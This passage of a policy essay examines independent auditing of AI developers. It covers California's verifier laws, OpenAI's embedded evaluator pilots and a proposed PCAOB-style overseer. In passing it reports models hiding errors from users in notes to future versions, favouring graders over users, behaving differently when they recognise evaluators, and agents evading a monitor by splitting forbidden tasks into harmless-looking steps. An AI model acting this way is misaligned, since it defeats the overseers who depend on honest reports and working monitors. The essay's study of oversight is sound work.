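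Transparency Coalition argues that reputation keeps auditors honest, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. Other firms may well have become more careful afterwards. But the penalty came only after the fraud was exposed, and a penalty that late would not prevent a disaster caused by an AI system.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of the AI evaluator METR, who told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them. This is one person's testimony, but METR has little to gain from casting doubt on its own independence.

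SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result would not stop Larch from choosing Birch. The IVOs' annual reports will summarise their methods, which would help outsiders judge the IVOs but would also let Larch try both approaches itself and hire the IVO whose evaluation it expects to pass.

Larch could benefit from shopping around even if every IVO were equally strict. Suppose an unsafe chatbot has a 20% chance of passing any one audit by luck. If Larch hires four IVOs and their results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Larch could then show its customers only the pass. The state could prevent this by making IVOs register every audit before it starts and publish the result afterward.

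### Taking the choice away from developers

Kalkar and three colleagues would let developers pay for verification but not choose the verifier. Their November 2026 paper draws on existing arrangements in finance, education, public health and science, and on other people's surveys, but contains no new data. Some of the polling comes from Fathom, which the Senate analysis lists as the source of SB 813. All four writers work for evaluation organisations, which could gain business if verification became compulsory. Their proposals deserve attention mainly because they address known weaknesses in earlier systems, though no one has shown that they work for AI.

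Under their plan, companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a proposal that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. An independent committee would reject technically inadequate proposals and compare the cost of the rest. If several IVOs qualified, the committee would rotate the work or hold a competition. Larch could object to Rowan because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but not because Rowan's test was harder.

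Birch and Rowan would then compete for the committee's approval instead of Larch's. Whether this improved their methods would depend on how well the committee could tell a good test from a well-written proposal. A committee that distrusted unfamiliar methods could also shut out new ideas as effectively as a rigid law. The paper proposes reserving part of the fund for new entrants and shared methods, which should help.

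The fund would pay an IVO for completing agreed stages, such as collecting the data, delivering evidence that others can inspect and submitting the final assessment. If the fee were $300,000, Rowan might receive $100,000 at each stage, whether Larch passed or failed, with no bonus for finding more faults. To be paid, Rowan would have to use certified evaluators and either follow its approved plan or document and justify any changes to it. SB 813 already bans fees that depend on the result, but under that law Rowan would still have to worry about whether Larch would hire it again. Having the committee assign the work would remove most of that pressure.

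### Settling disputes over access and methods

An independently chosen IVO still needs the developer's cooperation. Suppose Rowan asks for 10,000 real conversations to check whether Larch's chatbot refuses customers as often as it refuses testers. Larch says this would invade its customers' privacy and offers summary statistics instead. Kalkar and colleagues would send the dispute to an impartial arbitration authority, which could order Larch to hand over the conversations or rule that the statistics are enough. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets online platforms offer researchers alternative data.

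If Larch still withheld the evidence, Rowan could report that it was unable to reach a conclusion. This option matters because an IVO that could only pass or fail a system might pass Larch for lack of proof of a problem. A public statement for each audit would give the overall result and its limitations, so customers could see that Larch had not passed.

The paper also proposes that separate institutions test the verifiers' methods, much as nuclear regulators compare computer models' predictions with experimental data. Researchers could test Birch's and Rowan's methods in a similar way by running both tests on 20 older chatbots and checking which set of scores better matched the harmful help real users had received. The results would be better evidence than either IVO's marketing or a committee's review of their plans.

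Such studies will take time. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore phase in the requirements as methods improve, and have IVOs disclose when no reliable method exists. They would also limit each designation to particular kinds of work, so that an IVO qualified to assess AI tutors could not automatically assess a model's hacking skills.

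All this requires a body to designate IVOs, a fund administrator, certifiers of individual evaluators, validation institutions, an arbitration authority and expert panels for disputed findings. The paper acknowledges that many of these do not exist. California has so far given most of the work to one agency. It could start by assigning verifiers and registering audits in advance, neither of which depends on better evaluation science.

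### What California has done since September

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, following the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving AI agents. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the order requires the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required, and to complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months before AB 1405's deadline. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in January 2029.

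The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November, including whether to station IVOs inside the laboratories. The agency published its report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", that day, after consulting four outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a system in which the state would set mandatory baseline requirements for major developers. Licensed IVOs would turn those requirements into test procedures, assess the models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The assessments would cover training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The experts also recommended that California consider having officials assign the auditors.

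These changes would make audits compulsory, as in Illinois, but measure developers against the state's requirements instead of their own promises. Birch and Rowan could still turn the same requirement into different tests. If the state required chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, it would also have to decide whether to count one attempt or five. Otherwise, Larch's result would depend on which IVO the state assigned. Regulators who saw both IVOs' full findings could at least spot the difference and correct it.

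The experts also suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. A surcharge would discourage voluntary audits. If audits became compulsory, developers couldn't avoid the charge by skipping them, but any developer that still chose its own auditor would have another reason to pick a cheap one.

The recommendations have no legal force. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December. Under the laws Newsom signed in September, Larch can still decline to hire an IVO.

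## Evaluators chosen by the laboratories, and proposals for a body to oversee them

A developer that is not legally required to hire a verifier can still invite outside evaluators, on terms it negotiates with them. Suppose Larch asks Rowan to spend a month examining its chatbot. Rowan might run HelpCheck, read Larch's training records or look for faults that no existing test covers, so it may find problems that a fixed test would miss. But Rowan follows no shared specification and issues no certificate, so the public has to judge the findings by Rowan's reputation and by what the contract allowed Rowan to see and publish.

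### What the White House accord promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, in which each company commits to four layers of control:

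- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside assessment covers "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose Larch designs a monitor to catch half of its AI agents' attempts to break out of a test environment. If the monitor catches 52%, an evaluator could truthfully report that it works as intended, even though it misses almost half. The clause on outside assessment also doesn't mention publication, so a company could keep its promise without publishing the result.

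The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices themselves. Desai points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to do assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to submit to independent quality reviews. Her firm, Schellman, could probably meet those rules easily, but they would also stop a developer from hiring an evaluator with undisclosed business ties to it.

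### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord. The evaluators' staff will work inside the company on quite different questions. The fullest account of the terms is thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes OpenAI and Apollo Research at length.

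| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, saved versions from during training, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful actions) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
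| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking are good enough | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help find and fix faults | Internal models and systems |

Apollo's review is the broadest. Its six staff will spend four months checking four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developer's control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not occurred during OpenAI's internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim affects how far the others can be trusted, because if a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use could mean only that nobody noticed the behaviour.

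METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the work is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. They have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the clearest financial terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI, which provides only computing, devices and desks. This removes the most obvious reason to be lenient. But Transluce still has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it needs OpenAI's agreement for a larger assessment it hopes to do in early 2027.

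Goodfire's arrangement is closer to consultancy. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent evaluation of them.

### How much the evaluators can see

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access. Security screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but OpenAI could also withhold approval to keep out a well-known critic. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

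Access to employees is just as restricted. Apollo may interview only authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. An engineer who thought a safeguard was failing therefore could not tell Apollo in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

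OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The first contracts are difficult to negotiate, but Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

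The first public dispute came within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called Apollo's description a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Without the full contract, outsiders can't tell who is right. A shared specification could have helped by listing the models and training stages that any such assessment must cover.

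### Anthropic's pledge

Altman's promise was a response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who on 12 September proposed slowing the development of AI capabilities and placing outside evaluators inside the companies to confirm the slowdown. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

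OpenAI accepted the same limit on redactions in its agreement with Apollo. The main difference is that Anthropic pledged much broader access than OpenAI's evaluators got. But Altman's pledge was broad too, and the contracts that followed were narrower. The fair comparison will be between the companies' contracts, including which systems each company opens, which employees may talk, and who settles disagreements.

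### Who controls the report

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. Suppose Rowan hides 100 forbidden tasks among the normal work of Larch's agents, and the agents complete 30 without setting off the monitor. They do it by splitting each task into small steps that look harmless. Publishing those steps could help a criminal evade the monitor, and future models might learn the trick if the report ended up in their training data. Publishing the 30% figure would not reveal the method.

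A company can easily misuse this argument to redact embarrassing facts. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks a developer that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that commercial and political interests would decide what gets redacted. But if Chiodo would have Rowan publish the steps for repeating a dangerous result, he goes too far. A better rule would let Larch remove those steps but never the result or how serious it is.

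OpenAI's agreements only partly meet that standard. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and may say publicly if redactions significantly affected its conclusions. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If one of those models deceived its testers, Transluce could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report, but it could not tell the public. This gap is serious because an internal model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

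Apollo has a different restriction and cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. This protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI refused to confirm the statement, Apollo could report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

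OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, one of the principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. A limit like the 30 business days in the EU's Code of Practice would prevent laboratories from using the repair period to suppress a finding.

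### What outside evaluators have reported so far

The new pilots have barely begun: Transluce's six weeks start in early December, and Apollo's two planned reports are still to come. The closest example is the investigation that followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

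The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had significantly worse judgement than people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team was open about these problems, to its credit, but a reader still can't tell which parts of the analysis a person checked.

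Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI gives a better idea of what access to training can reveal. They found that as reinforcement learning progresses, a model can increasingly favour what it thinks its grader wants over what the user asked for. OpenAI also reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who tested only the finished model might not have seen those notes.

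Working inside a company can also distort an evaluator's results. In August, Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator using OpenAI's systems in OpenAI's office could easily appear to be an employee, and so see better behaviour than an ordinary customer would.

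### A proposal to audit the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for replacing these private arrangements. Independent auditors would get secure access to confidential information, check leading developers' claims about safety and security, and examine each company as a whole as well as its models. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and AIUC, all of which could gain business from the plan.

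Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses particular systems.
- **AAL-2** requires more confidential access, takes less of what the company says on trust and covers risks across the whole organisation. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
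- **AAL-3** would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted, but is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

OpenAI's pilots would probably count as AAL-1. Some of the access is unusually deep, but each evaluator sees only a limited part of the company, and OpenAI chooses which part.

The plan would also create an accreditation programme for auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialties. A firm might qualify to assess cybersecurity but not the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the firms and could revoke their accreditation. The government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards. This body is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the firms that audit companies listed on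 US stock markets.

### Where the PCAOB came from

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after two accounting frauds. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in partnerships that it kept off its accounts, and the telephone company WorldCom had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments. Arthur Andersen audited both. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services, and it could have lost both fees by auditing honestly. At the time the accounting profession largely regulated itself, and the large firms reviewed each other's work.

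The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes the standards for their work, inspects a selection of their audits, and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The government's financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its standards and budget. Only two of the five may be current or former certified accountants. Most of its funding comes from a fee that listed companies must pay, even if they dislike an inspection.

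Inspections could work similarly for AI. Suppose Rowan reports that it read 2,000 transcripts from Larch's agents and found no sabotage. The overseer could check Rowan's work without repeating the whole audit by having its own experts read 40 of the transcripts, drawn at random. If Rowan had misjudged 10% of the transcripts, the sample would have about a 98.5% chance of containing at least one of its mistakes (1 − 0.9⁴⁰).

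The PCAOB has had its own problems with people moving between regulator and industry. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges that included this misconduct. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. The overseer's staff should face the same rule.

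### Would an overseer solve the right problem?

Financial auditors have thousands of possible clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different plan for private assessors, counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so an AI auditor that offends one could lose a fifth of its market. An overseer can punish bad work afterwards, but the auditor would still have a strong reason to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Having an independent body assign the auditors, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest for verifiers, would address the problem more directly.

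The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government-run assessment of so few companies could be faster and more independent. But the government would need enough experts to keep up with every release. Under the plan the institute reviews, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone will be skilled and fast enough.

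Evaluators who work inside a company may also grow too friendly with its staff. Edwards calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo agrees but argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them out of the building would make the audit worse. Disclosing financial ties doesn't address friendships, but rotating the evaluators would help, as would inspections by people who had never worked in the developer's office.

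CDT is also concerned that assessments may neglect the harms that affect people most. OpenAI's pilots focus on misbehaving models and the safeguards against them. That work is important, but it would not show whether a chatbot makes suicidal users worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a broader plan that covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction and self-harm. Its summary doesn't mention discrimination in hiring, but auditors could treat that as unintended behaviour that harms other people. They would be more likely to look for it if the standard listed it.

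Accreditation could also shut out newcomers. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which few universities or charities could afford. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors subcontract or form consortia. If groups could be accredited in a single specialty, a small group that studied self-harm could join a larger firm's team without learning how to audit data centres. It would still depend on the larger firm to invite it, unless the overseer required teams to include such expertise.

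Even a good audit may have no consequences. US law requires listed companies to file audited accounts, so an auditor's refusal to approve them causes immediate trouble. No comparable rule requires OpenAI to act on Apollo's findings, though under the accord, its board committee is supposed to make sure problems get fixed. To add pressure, Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits of the AI they buy and require developers with government contracts to carry insurance for AI risks. A developer that didn't want government business could ignore both requirements.

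### Is it too early to certify evaluators?

Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that took decades to develop. AI auditors have nothing similar, and certifying today's methods could make poor ones hard to replace. For example, in Transluce's research, older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to. Newer models don't, though they may still recognise the person. A certified test that searched the reasoning for such remarks would have worked on the older models but would give false reassurance about newer ones.

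Experts also disagree about what should replace such tests. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reading random conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. A standard that required only one approach would probably miss faults that the other could find.

This is a good argument against certifying particular tests, but not against rules for how evaluators behave. An evaluator can disclose its income, keep proper records and report what the developer refused to show it, whatever methods it uses. Brundage and colleagues would standardise the process but let auditors choose their methods, and each conclusion would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true. An overseer could start with rules of conduct and certify a method only after several teams had shown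 that it found known faults. Until then, accredited evaluators would need to label their methods as experimental, so that customers didn't take accreditation as proof that the methods worked.

If rule-making waits until the science matures, developers will remain free to offer each evaluator different terms, as OpenAI has done. The AI Evaluator Forum has already published a standard for working conditions, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If Apollo and METR did the same, readers could compare what OpenAI allowed each evaluator to see.
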